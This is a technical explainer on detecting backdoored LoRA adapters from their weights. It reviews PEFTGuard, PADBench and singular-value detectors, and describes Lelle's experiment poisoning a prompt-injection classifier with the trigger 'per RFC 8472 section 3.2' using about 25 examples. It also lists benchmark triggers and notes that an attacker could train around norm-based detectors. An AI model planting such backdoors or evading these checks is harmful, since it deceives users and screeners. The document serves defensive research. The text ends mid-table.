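# Detecting backdoored adapters from their weights without knowing the trigger

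## What a shared adapter is and how one can hide a backdoor

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a large neural network behaves. That network, called the base model, is public, and its own weights stay the same. People train adapters to make a general language model better at one job, such as turning questions into database queries, or to give an image generator a new style. Many of them upload their adapters for others to use. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, had over 10,000 adapters in January 2024. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) refers to hundreds of thousands.

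Most people who download an adapter know little about it beyond what the uploader chose to write. An attacker can therefore upload one with a backdoor, which is behaviour the attacker has chosen that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger might be a rare word, a phrase or a style of writing. A user whose inputs never contain it won't see the behaviour, so an afternoon of testing provides little evidence that the adapter is clean. Researchers hope that a backdoored adapter also differs from a clean one in some way that a screener can find without knowing the trigger, either in its weights or in its responses to well-chosen test inputs.

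### Inside the file

The usual kind of adapter is the LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. A transformer, the design behind current language models, consists of layers, and each layer does most of its work by multiplying a list of numbers by large matrices. These matrices are the projections: query, key, value and output in the layer's attention block, and in many models gate, up and down in its MLP block. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each matrix W and learning something to add to it. For an input x the layer then computes

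Wx + ΔWx, where ΔW = (α/r) · BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is often 8 or 16 when d and k are in the thousands. The trainer picks the constant α, and α/r is the scaling factor. ΔW is the weight update. A starts with random values and B starts with all zeros, so a new adapter changes nothing.

An adapter is small because it stores two thin matrices instead of one big one. Hu and colleagues worked with GPT-3, whose query matrix in each layer is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B and A together have 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 entries. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 96 layers therefore takes about 19 million numbers, which Hu and colleagues stored in roughly 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

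According to Hugging Face's documentation page *PEFT checkpoint format*, the weight file of a LoRA adapter contains the A and B matrices for each adapted projection and nothing from the base model. A separate configuration file gives the rank r, α and usually the name of the base model. The weight file therefore doesn't include the scaling factor, which Hugging Face's *LoRA* page gives as α/r in the original rule and α/√r in a later variant. When α and r are both 16, the factor is 1 under the first rule and 4 under the second, so a screener who multiplies B by A and ignores the configuration can misjudge the size of the update by a factor of 4.

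Different pairs of B and A can give the same ΔW. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves their product unchanged, so the adapted model behaves identically. It therefore makes more sense to measure ΔW than to measure B and A separately, although a detector can still take B and A as input. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model and published only the sum, subtracting the base model's original weights W recovers ΔW.

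### What singular values measure

Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. Each piece takes how far the input points along v, multiplies that by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. The strengths are called singular values and are listed from largest to smallest. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, so no piece duplicates another. A LoRA update of rank r has at most r non-zero singular values. To find them with little computation, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce B and A to a single r-by-r matrix with the same non-zero singular values. At rank 16, the decomposition therefore runs on a 16-by-16 matrix however large the model is.

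Two hypothetical rank-3 updates have singular values (8, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 3), and each set sums to 10.

| Measure | (8, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 8 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm | 8.12 | 5.83 |
| Share of the largest value | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Spectral entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.64 | 1.09 |

The largest singular value is the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm measures the update's overall size and is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give √(64 + 1 + 1) = 8.12, and 4, 3 and 3 give √(16 + 9 + 9) = 5.83.

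The share of the largest value is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values, and it measures how far one direction dominates. It is 8/10 for the first update and 4/10 for the second. Dividing σ₁² by the sum of the squared values would give 0.97 and 0.47, so it matters which version a detector uses. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the unsquared values. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the strength is spread. Dividing each singular value by the sum gives fractions p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃). With three values the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10, which the second update nearly reaches. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of directions, about 1.9 for the first update and 3.0 for the second.

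Doubling α doubles the largest value and the norm, even though α is a setting unrelated to what the adapter learned. Doubling α does not change the share or the entropy.

A rule like "if this phrase appears, give that answer" could fit in a single piece of the decomposition, with v picking up the phrase and u pushing towards the answer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues build their detector on the expectation that a backdoored adapter will have a few dominant singular values and low entropy. But harmless adapters can be concentrated too. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices to write database queries and got 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. When they compared a rank-8 with a rank-64 adapter for the same model, the top singular directions overlapped and most of the others did not, and they suspected that those others held mostly random noise from training.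 An ordinary task may therefore need only one strong direction. The detector depends on backdoored adapters being more concentrated than clean ones on the same base model, and only measurements on many adapters can show whether they are.

### A worked example: the classifier that trusts RFC 8472

Lelle's experiment shows how little it takes to plant a backdoor. The adapter is advertised as protecting other software against prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model drop its instructions and follow new ones. It reads a prompt and answers INJECTION or BENIGN. The base model is Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open language model, and the adapter has rank 16 and covers all seven projections. The training data are 546 labelled prompts from a public collection. Another 116 prompts, 60 of them injections, are held back for testing.

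To plant the backdoor, Lelle copied a random selection of the injection prompts, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards), and changed its label to BENIGN. Lelle added these altered copies to the training set alongside the unchanged originals, then trained as usual for 200 steps. The phrase is the trigger, and the attacker wants the model to label injection prompts that contain it as BENIGN.

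Clean accuracy is the share of the 116 trigger-free test prompts that the adapter labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of the 60 injection prompts that the adapter lets through when the trigger is placed in front of them. Lelle counts an unreadable answer as a success for the attacker, reasoning that a filter that returns gibberish has not blocked the prompt.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training runs |
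|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% | 1 |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% | 3 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 95.4% | 3 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 96.8% | 3 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 95.7% | 3 |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% | 1 |
| 50 | 100% | 94.8% | 1 |

With 25 poisoned examples in the training data, the backdoor works every time. The backdoored adapter still has the same clean accuracy as an adapter trained with none (95.7%) and catches the same share of injections without the trigger (91.7%), so the standard test set would not reveal the backdoor.

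Lelle reports that the 25 poisoned examples make up 4.2% of the training set. Adding 25 examples to the original 546 makes them 4.4% of the enlarged set of 571, while 4.2% would fit 23 examples out of 546. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding, but it is relevant to anyone comparing poisoning rates between papers.

Results varied between runs in the transition between roughly 15 and 25 poisoned examples, which the averages do not show. At 22 examples, the three runs had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes this to which injection prompts were drawn for poisoning. That may well be right, but the random seed that determined the prompts also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment does not separate the three possible causes. The start of the transition is also uncertain, because Lelle trained no adapters with 11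 to 14 poisoned examples.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the model, the adapter's rank and the trigger. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which a real user would be more likely to deploy than the small model, was also easier to poison. Five poisoned examples gave 58% attack success, and 15 were enough for saturation. On the small model, 25 examples gave only 53% success with an adapter of rank 8, but 100% with ranks 16 and 32. A longer trigger made of common English words, about an "admin token", averaged 79% with 25 examples.

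In the table, the 1.5-billion-parameter adapter trained with five poisoned examples had an attack success of zero, so the attempt to plant a backdoor failed. The definition used here is based on behaviour, so this adapter counts as clean. A study that labels adapters by their training data will count it as backdoored, and will record a miss when a detector classifies it as clean.

### Who controls what

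The attacker is the person who trains and uploads the adapter. In Lelle's threat model, the attacker chooses the training data and the training procedure, including the loss function, can test the adapter without limit before publishing it, and writes its description page. Sun and colleagues assume a similar attacker with narrower control, who poisons the fine-tuning data, and they point out that consumer-grade graphics cards are enough to do this. In both accounts, the attacker wants the adapter to perform well on its advertised task so that people will download it.

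The base model is out of the attacker's reach, because it is public and anyone can verify its weights against a published checksum. The attacker also can't control what the user or the hosting site does with the adapter file once it is released. Lelle also rules out tampering with a user's prompts. That limit hardly protects an injection filter, because the filter's job is to read text from strangers, and the attacker can be one of them and supply the trigger.

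The screener might be a single user or a site that hosts adapters. They have the weights of the adapter and the base model, but not the training data, the trigger or the target behaviour, which is what the adapter does when the trigger appears. Someone who suspects that an injection filter has a backdoor can at least guess that the attacker wants it to output BENIGN. But a general chat adapter's hidden behaviour could be an insult, a leaked password or a subtle bug in generated code, and the screener doesn't know which to look for.

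Studies differ in what else they assume. Lelle's screener knows the advertised task and may have a trusted adapter for the same task. Sun and colleagues assume the screener has only the weights, without even the task or the training settings (in practice the configuration file discloses the rank and α, though not the learning rate or the number of steps). Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume access to the weights alone, and that the attacker is not trying to evade their detector. The latter is a strong assumption, because an attacker who controls the loss function could train an adapter to have whatever norm or entropy the detector treats as benign. Lelle's experiment uses plain data poisoning and default-looking settings, which is about the least sophisticated attack such an attacker could attempt.

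### From a measurement to a verdict

A weight-only detector screens an adapter by computing a statistic of its weight update ΔW, such as the norm or entropy, without running the model. This is quick and doesn't require the trigger. To judge whether the result is suspicious, the screener has to compare it with results from reference adapters known to be clean or known to be backdoored. The comparison is fair only if those references resemble the adapter under test in base model, rank and probably much else. For example, Hu and colleagues measured a Frobenius norm of 6.91 for the update to one of GPT-3's query matrices at rank 4, and 3.57 for the same matrix at rank 64. So although a weight-only detector reads only the weights of the suspect file, it usually depends on a collection of other adapters that somebody had to train and label.

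A screener can also load the adapter, run the model on prompts with various phrases in front, and check whether any phrase flips the answer. A flip is much stronger evidence than an odd singular value because anyone can repeat it. But if no probe comes near the trigger, a backdoored adapter looks clean. Probing also needs references, because clean classifiers make mistakes too and the screener must know how many to expect. Lelle tried both weight statistics and probes on the RFC adapters.

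One of those probing tests illustrates how researchers score detectors. It gave a suspicion score to each of 34 adapters, 30 trained on poisoned data and 4 clean.

- **Recall** is the share of backdoored adapters that the detector flags. The test flagged 25 of the 30, so recall was 83%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of clean adapters that it wrongly flags, here 0 of 4.
- **AUC** ignores the threshold and looks only at the ranking. Pair every backdoored adapter with every clean one, which makes 30 × 4 = 120 pairs, and count how often the backdoored one has the higher score. The AUC was 0.908, or about 109 pairs out of 120. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0.

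The false-positive rate of zero was guaranteed, because Lelle chose the lowest threshold that flagged none of the four clean adapters. Lelle warns that the rate may not hold for clean adapters in general. Four is also a very small sample, since a detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still pass all four one time in sixteen. All five backdoored adapters that the detector missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range where the backdoor itself often fails, so recall would have been higher in a study with only fully working backdoors.

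Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because clean adapters presumably far outnumber backdoored ones. Suppose a site holds 100,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored, and runs a detector with 83% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 83 backdoored adapters but also flags 999 clean ones, so only about one in thirteen flagged adapters is backdoored. A researcher needs hundreds of clean adapters to establish that a false-positive rate is as low as 1%.

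### The same mechanism with another purpose

Computing these scores requires knowing which adapters are backdoored. Researchers know this in an experiment because they made the adapters, but it is less clear for adapters on a public site. Fine-tuning often teaches a model conditional behavior, such as replying in French when the question is in French or declining when someone asks for medical advice. "Answer BENIGN when the text cites RFC 8472" has the same form, but it is a backdoor because someone secretly added it to get attacks past the filter. The numbers in B and A don't show why a condition is there or whether the uploader disclosed it.

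Some people plant triggers for legitimate reasons. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes owners who train their own model to give a fixed response to a secret key, so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs.

 

*Backdoor4Good* (2026) describes beneficial uses of backdoors, such as triggers that unlock a model for particular users or switch on refusals. A detector that flagged an adapter with such a trigger would correctly identify a backdoor, but the backdoor would not be harmful.

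Other triggers arise without anyone planting them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained in the standard way on clean data, including a language model downloaded from a public source, have weaknesses similar to injected backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier answer "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the training data. They also built a deliberate backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Afterwards, a hat on any other subject pushed the classifier towards "cat". Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, there is no answer to whether a detector should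 flag the hats, because a trigger is just another feature that the model learned to use.

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is about finding poisoned images in a training set, and it doesn't carry over to adapters unchanged. Someone screening an adapter never sees the training set but does have the base model, and so can isolate exactly what the uploader added. Detection still requires an assumption, though. They assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. The corresponding assumption for adapters is that a planted condition leaves a different pattern in ΔW from the conditions that ordinary training produces, and a weight-only detector can be no more reliable than that assumption.

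## Classifiers trained on the adapter's raw weights

A screener who doesn't know what pattern a backdoor leaves in ΔW can try to have a machine-learning model find it. The recipe is to make many adapters, plant backdoors in some of them, label each one, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their weights. PEFTGuard works this way. Sun and colleagues posted it in November 2024, published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, and describe it as the first backdoor detector built for adapters. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of training methods that LoRA belongs to.)

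They first plotted the query updates of LoRA adapters for RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into points on a plane and puts similar lists close together. The clean and backdoored adapters separated to some extent in every layer.

### From adapter file to classifier

Sun and colleagues draw random samples from a dataset, poison some of the samples, and fine-tune the base model on each one to produce an adapter. They label each adapter according to whether its training sample was poisoned.

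The next step turns each adapter into an input of fixed size. The shapes of B and A depend on the rank, but their product always has the shape of the base model's matrix, so PEFTGuard multiplies them to rebuild the query and value updates in each layer. The same classifier can then take both rank-8 and rank-256 adapters. PEFTGuard's formula leaves out the scaling factor. Omitting it is harmless as long as all the adapters have the same α and rank.

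Llama-2-7B, the base model in most of their experiments, has 32 layers, and its query and value matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. Stacking the query and value updates from every layer gives a tensor, or multi-dimensional array, of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 1.07 billion numbers. The B and A matrices that produce these updates hold 134 million numbers at rank 256 and 8.4 million at rank 16. The tensor is therefore 8 times as large as the adapter at rank 256 and 128 times as large at rank 16, but it contains no more information.

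The classifier has a convolutional layer, which condenses the tensor by applying the same small filters across it, followed by fully connected layers. Skipping the convolution isn't practical because a fully connected first layer with just 100 units would need 107 billion weights, about fifteen times as many as Llama-2-7B has.

The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how it condenses the tensor. On one set of adapters, the original design was 98.3% accurate. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with average pooling, which keeps only the mean of each region, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Max pooling, which keeps the largest entry of each region, gave 89.3%. A plausible explanation is that positive and negative entries cancel out in the averages, removing most of the pattern, while the largest entries preserve a good part of it. Averaging did preserve some information,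 since the AUC was 0.742, but the classifier's threshold was useless.

### PADBench

Sun and colleagues released their adapters as a public collection, PADBench. Their list of its contents adds up to 13,300 adapters, of which 5,900 are clean and 7,400 are backdoored. Backdoored adapters outnumber clean ones because several attacks on the same dataset share one set of clean adapters.

The language datasets are IMDB (film reviews to label as positive or negative), AG News (news items to sort by topic), SQuAD (questions about a passage) and two sets of general instructions with toxic answers mixed in. For every attack, the poisoning rate is 5%. On IMDB and AG News, Sun and colleagues use four kinds of trigger:

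- RIPPLES inserts a rare string such as "cf" or "mb" at a random position.
- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie with friends.
- Syntactic rewrites the text to follow one sentence structure, a subordinate clause and then a main clause, as in "When the rain stopped, the children went out."
- StyleBkd rewrites the text in a biblical style.

Syntactic and StyleBkd have no trigger word, so a search for suspicious phrases would not find them. The attacker wants the model to label a triggered film review "positive" and a triggered news item "World". On SQuAD, the trigger "no cross, no crown" makes the model answer "idiot". The two instruction sets make the model produce toxic text. The trigger is the word "SolidGoldMagikarp" in toxic-backdoors-alpaca and a sentence containing "Manchester United" in toxic-backdoors-hard.

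Besides Llama-2-7B, the language models are Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, ChatGLM-6B-v2, Flan-T5-XL and RoBERTa-base. Most adapters are plain LoRA, but PADBench also covers four variants. QLoRA trains the adapter on a base model compressed to 4 bits, LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A, DoRA treats the size and direction of the weights separately, and AdaLoRA changes the rank of individual updates during training.

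The collection is less varied than its size suggests. It has 36 configurations, and the 50 or 250 backdoored adapters in each differ mainly in the sample of training data. About 9,300 of the adapters are for Llama-2-7B, and 8,800 come from the two toxic sets, which each have a single trigger. The default rank is 256, well above the 8 or 16 often used.

The backdoors are realistic in that they barely hurt ordinary performance. Clean IMDB adapters average 97.0% accuracy, and the backdoored ones average between 96.0% and 97.3%, depending on the attack.

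### Results on adapters from the same process

For each configuration, Sun and colleagues train a classifier on 80% of the adapters and test it on the other 20%. A typical experiment has 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, with 40 of the 400 training adapters used for validation. They train the classifier three times and report the average. The results below are for rank-256 LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B.

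| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Fixed phrase | 99.7% | 100% |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | Odd word | 96.4% | 100% |
| toxic-backdoors-hard | Sentence with a set name | 92.6% | 100% |
| AG News | Rare strings | 94.8% | 100% |
| AG News | Fixed sentence | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| AG News | Sentence structure | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| AG News | Biblical style | 92.7% | 100% |
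| IMDB | Rare strings | 94.3% | 100% |
| IMDB | Fixed sentence | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| IMDB | Sentence structure | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Biblical style | 94.9% | 99.7% |

The subtler triggers are no harder to detect than the crude ones. This makes some sense because the method doesn't use text, although a trigger spread across a whole sentence could have left a more diffuse trace in the weights.

Changing the base model made little difference either. With a separate classifier for each, accuracy ranged from 98.3% on RoBERTa-base to 100% on four of the seven language models. Accuracy ranged from 98% to 100% across the LoRA variants, again with a separate classifier for each. Sun and colleagues also trained adapters that modified only the query, only the key or only the value projection, raising the rank to keep the number of trained weights the same. Detection was 100% in each case, so the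 signal doesn't depend on one particular projection and seems to appear in whichever weights are trained.

The classifier needs surprisingly few examples. On toxic-backdoors-hard, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy and an AUC of 0.995, and with 200 or more the accuracy was 100%. (The validation set added another 40 labelled adapters.)

Two further tests used models that take images as input. For ViT-base, an image classifier, the trigger was a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of small photographs, and detection accuracy was 99.7%. For Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, the trigger was the phrase "no cross, no crown" in the question, and the attacker's intended answer was "BOMB". Detection accuracy was 99.3%, although the backdoor worked only 65% of the time.

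Only about 50 of the 100 test adapters are clean, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag none of them about one time in thirteen. The near-perfect results across many configurations make a high false-positive rate less likely, but each configuration has its own classifier, so pooling the results doesn't give the error rate of any single one.

### Comparison with older detectors

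Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four existing detectors that were designed for whole language models and that all run the model. T-Miner trains a text generator to produce sequences that may contain the trigger. AttenTD inserts candidate trigger words and looks for anomalies in the model's attention. PICCOLO works backwards from the model's output to find words the model is unusually sensitive to.

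The method most similar to PEFTGuard is MNTD, from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019). MNTD trains a classifier on "shadow models", which are clean and backdoored networks that the defender makes for the purpose. The classifier judges each network from its responses to a set of queries, and training adjusts the queries along with the classifier. PEFTGuard also learns from examples the defender makes, but its classifier uses the weights instead of the responses.

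The first test used RoBERTa-base adapters for IMDB with the fixed-sentence trigger. The second used Llama-2-7B adapters trained on toxic-backdoors-hard. Only MNTD and PEFTGuard apply to the second test, because the other three methods need a model that chooses from a small set of labels.

| Detector | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: AUC | Instructions: accuracy | Instructions: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
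| T-Miner | 50% | 0.500 | – | – |
| AttenTD | 50% | 0.606 | – | – |
| PICCOLO | 76% | 0.890 | – | – |
| MNTD | 88% | 0.937 | 51% | 0.510 |
| PEFTGuard | 99% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |

Part of PEFTGuard's lead over T-Miner, AttenTD and PICCOLO comes from having trained on hundreds of labelled adapters with the same trigger, task and base model as the adapters it is tested on. The other three look for signs of a trigger in the model under test. Two of them were also poorly suited to this comparison. Sun and colleagues point out that T-Miner was designed for an older kind of network, and that AttenTD tries single words while the trigger here was a sentence.

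MNTD is the fairer comparison because it also learns from labelled examples. Its drop from 88% to 51% suggests that a model's responses are poor evidence of a backdoor when it writes free text, since the text varies with context with or without one. But the two tests also differ in base model and trigger, so free text may not account for the whole drop.

In the experiments above, PEFTGuard's training and test adapters have the same attack settings, but in practice the defender doesn't know the attacker's strategy. Xu and colleagues address this with "jumbo learning", which samples shadow models from a wide range of attack settings in the hope that the classifier will generalise to others.

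### What the classifier may have learned

These results are good evidence that clean and backdoored adapters are separable when the same process made them all. A classifier with a billion inputs could fit almost any labels on 360 training examples, even random ones, but it could label 100 new adapters correctly only if the two groups differed in some consistent way.

It is much less clear that the difference is the backdoor. The AdaLoRA adapters in PADBench give the most reason for doubt. Their attack success rate averages 11%, so the trigger usually does nothing, yet PEFTGuard separated them from clean adapters with 100% accuracy. Its detection evidently doesn't depend on a working backdoor. It may be picking up the effect of toxic text in the training data, whether or not the model learned to tie that text to a trigger. Sun and colleagues deliberately included weak adapters, reasoning that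 a model which only sometimes produces toxic output is still a risk. That's a reasonable policy for a hosting site, but it means that a high detection score partly measures how well PEFTGuard detects poisoned training data.

To help settle this, someone could train adapters on correctly labelled film reviews, some of them in a biblical style, and run the adapters through the classifier for StyleBkd. If it flagged them, it would be detecting the style rather than the hidden rule. Adapters with harmless conditional behaviour would be another useful control. PADBench includes neither kind, since its clean adapters are trained on ordinary samples of the same datasets.

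Work on whole networks has run into the same difficulty. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a linear classifier, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds the results, could separate clean from poisoned networks of the same architecture. It often could, on collections from public competitions that included image classifiers and language models. In one collection of image classifiers, the average Frobenius norm of the weight tensors separated the two groups no better than chance, but a classifier given each tensor's norm separately reached 64% accuracy. Huster and colleagues write that they have no strong justification for why these features should work.

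One finding by Huster and colleagues helps explain why PEFTGuard can work from raw weights. A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so in networks trained from random starting weights, the same position in a matrix can play different roles. Huster and colleagues had to sort the weights by value to get good results on such networks. For networks fine-tuned from a common starting model, sorting made detection slightly worse, probably because the positions already corresponded and sorting discarded that information. Adapters for one base model also share a starting point. Huster and colleagues subtracted the common starting model from each network, and a LoRA file gives this difference directly.

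PEFTGuard's input tensor keeps layers and projections in separate slices, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues are a little unfair in criticising it for treating an adapter as an undifferentiated mass of parameters. But the classifier outputs a score without showing which properties of the weights led to it, and Sun and colleagues themselves leave explaining backdoor patterns to future work.

Not knowing the property makes it hard to predict how a classifier will perform on adapters from strangers. People who upload adapters choose their own data, learning rate, number of steps and purpose, and any of these could move the weights further than a backdoor does. Even within PADBench, accuracy often fell to around 50% when the test adapters had a kind of trigger that was missing from the training set. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) use PADBench to develop their own detector,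 but caution that PADBench cannot capture the full variety of adapters in practice and provides only query and value weights. Sun and colleagues list some configurations with key and output projections, but none of their language-model configurations covers the MLP block. Lelle's RFC 8472 adapter modifies all seven projections, and standard PEFTGuard would read only two of them. If an attacker trained only the MLP projections, those two updates would be zero, leaving nothing to classify.

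### Memory, and a new classifier for each model shape

PEFTGuard turns every Llama-2-7B adapter into a 4 GiB input, however small the original file, because it stores 1.07 billion numbers at 4 bytes each. Sun and colleagues train on four adapters at a time, which takes 16 GiB before counting the classifier itself. Pitzalis and colleagues tried to train PEFTGuard on 850 adapters and calculated that holding them all in memory would take about 3.3 TiB, while their machines had about 120 GiB. They loaded the adapters from disk as needed instead, and training completed slightly less than three passes through the data in 24 hours. Classifying the test adapters took another 1.2 hours. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but the inputs would still be as large, because PEFTGuard undoes the compression that makes LoRA files small.

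The fixed input size also ties a classifier to one model shape. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers and matrices of 5,120 by 5,120, so its adapters don't fit a classifier made for Llama-2-7B. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say detection stayed strong when they shrank adapters for different models to a common size and trained one classifier on all of them, but they give no figures and say that performance on a model outside the training set still needs study. A classifier might not work on another model even if the shapes match. If it relies on particular positions in the matrices, those positions would have to play similar roles in both base models, and there is no reason to expect that of two models trained separately.

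Each new shape therefore requires a new set of labelled adapters. Sun and colleagues argue that this is manageable because 100 training adapters can be enough, but that figure comes from a test with one dataset and one trigger. At 100 adapters per shape, a site hosting adapters for 50 differently shaped base models would need at least 5,000 fine-tuning runs, and would have to decide in advance which triggers to plant.

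## Detectors built on singular values and norms

PEFTGuard's classifier learns a pattern from about a billion numbers per Llama-2-7B adapter. The alternative is to judge an adapter on a few properties of ΔW that a backdoor might affect. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use 20 numbers, and Lelle uses one. Both report perfect separation between clean and poisoned adapters. "Poisoned" here means trained on poisoned data, whether or not the backdoor works.

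Researchers disagree about what distinguishes backdoored adapters from clean ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected a backdoor to concentrate the weight update in a few directions, and they took their first results as confirmation. Lelle tested the same idea, called it "decisively rejected", and found that poisoned updates are slightly larger than clean ones.

### From two thin matrices to 20 numbers

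Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, WSD (for weight-space detection), reads the query, key, value and output updates in a single layer of the model, layer 21. It needs the singular values of each update and can get them without forming ΔW. It uses QR factorisation, which splits a tall, thin matrix into two factors. Q has the same shape as the original, and its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. R is a small square matrix. WSD factorises B and the transpose of A, which is A with its rows and columns swapped:

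B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂

R₁ and R₂ are both r by r. Substituting them into the product gives

ΔW = BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The r-by-r matrix in brackets is the core. If its singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, then

ΔW = (Q₁U) Σ (Q₂V)ᵀ

Multiplying by Q₁ moves vectors from r dimensions into d dimensions without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The columns of Q₁U therefore still have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of the columns of Q₂V. The last line is therefore a singular value decomposition of ΔW, so ΔW has the same non-zero singular values as the core.

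This is easy to check with a rank-1 update. Let B be the column (3, 4), which has length 5, and A the row (5, 12), which has length 13. R₁ and R₂ are then 5 and 13, and the core is their product, 65. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix with rows (15, 36) and (20, 48). Its squared entries add up to 4,225, so its Frobenius norm is also 65.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 update of rank 16, each QR factorisation takes roughly 2 × 4,096 × 16², or 2 million, operations, while decomposing the full matrix takes on the order of 4,096³, or 69 billion.

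WSD calculates five statistics for each of the four updates: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the Frobenius norm, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis. Kurtosis is high when a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest. It is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

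Kurtosis depends on the individual entries of ΔW, so the core alone doesn't determine it, but it is still related to concentration. If the entries of every input and output direction look like independent draws from a bell curve, an update with a single direction has a kurtosis of 9, while one with 16 equally strong directions has about 3.4.

WSD puts the resulting 20 numbers on a common scale by comparing them with the reference adapters. It then applies logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. WSD learns only 20 weights and a constant, so it has far less capacity than PEFTGuard to memorise its training examples.

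### Perfect scores on three base models

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested WSD on three base models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they calibrated WSD, including its threshold, on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for every model.

They also scored each feature on its own, using the calibration adapters. Some did well alone, but none was the best on all three models, so WSD keeps all 20. WSD's perfect score therefore doesn't establish that concentration is what marks a backdoor, because eight of the 20 features (the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, for four projections each) measure size.

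The first version of the study made a stronger claim for concentration. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, from February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues added the four updates together and calculated five statistics from the sum. It isn't clear how they added them, since the key and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B, the one model they tested, have fewer rows than its query and output matrices. Out of a total weight of 1, logistic regression gave kurtosis 0.452, the share of the largest singular value 0.353, the Frobenius norm 0.097, the largest singular value 0.056 and entropy 0.042. The researchers concluded that backdoors produce peaked, concentrated updates. Entropy's small weight isn't evidence against this, because entropy overlaps heavily with the share of the largest singular value, and a regression can put most of the weight on either.

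That version classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones correctly, for an accuracy of 97%. The abstract gives the false-positive rate as "less than 2%", but one false alarm in 50 is exactly 2%. With so few clean adapters, the true rate could be as high as 9% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

The first version also works through the calculation for a sample poisoned adapter, but the numbers are inconsistent. The largest singular value is 8.5 and its share is 0.92, so the singular values add up to 8.5/0.92, or 9.24. The Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum, yet it is given as 12.3. The entropy of 2.1 is also impossible, because a share of 0.92 would keep it below 1. The example may be only illustrative, in which case it doesn't affect the 97%, but it isn't a reliable guide to what a backdoored adapter looks like.

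### How realistic the WSD test is

All the adapters in the main experiment modify only layer 21. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose that layer because clean and poisoned adapters differed most clearly there. They tested a few layers and ranks and gave each setting a separability score, which is the average of four measures, each rescaled so that the worst setting tested gets 0 and the best gets 1.

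| Layer | Rank | Separability score |
|---|---|---|
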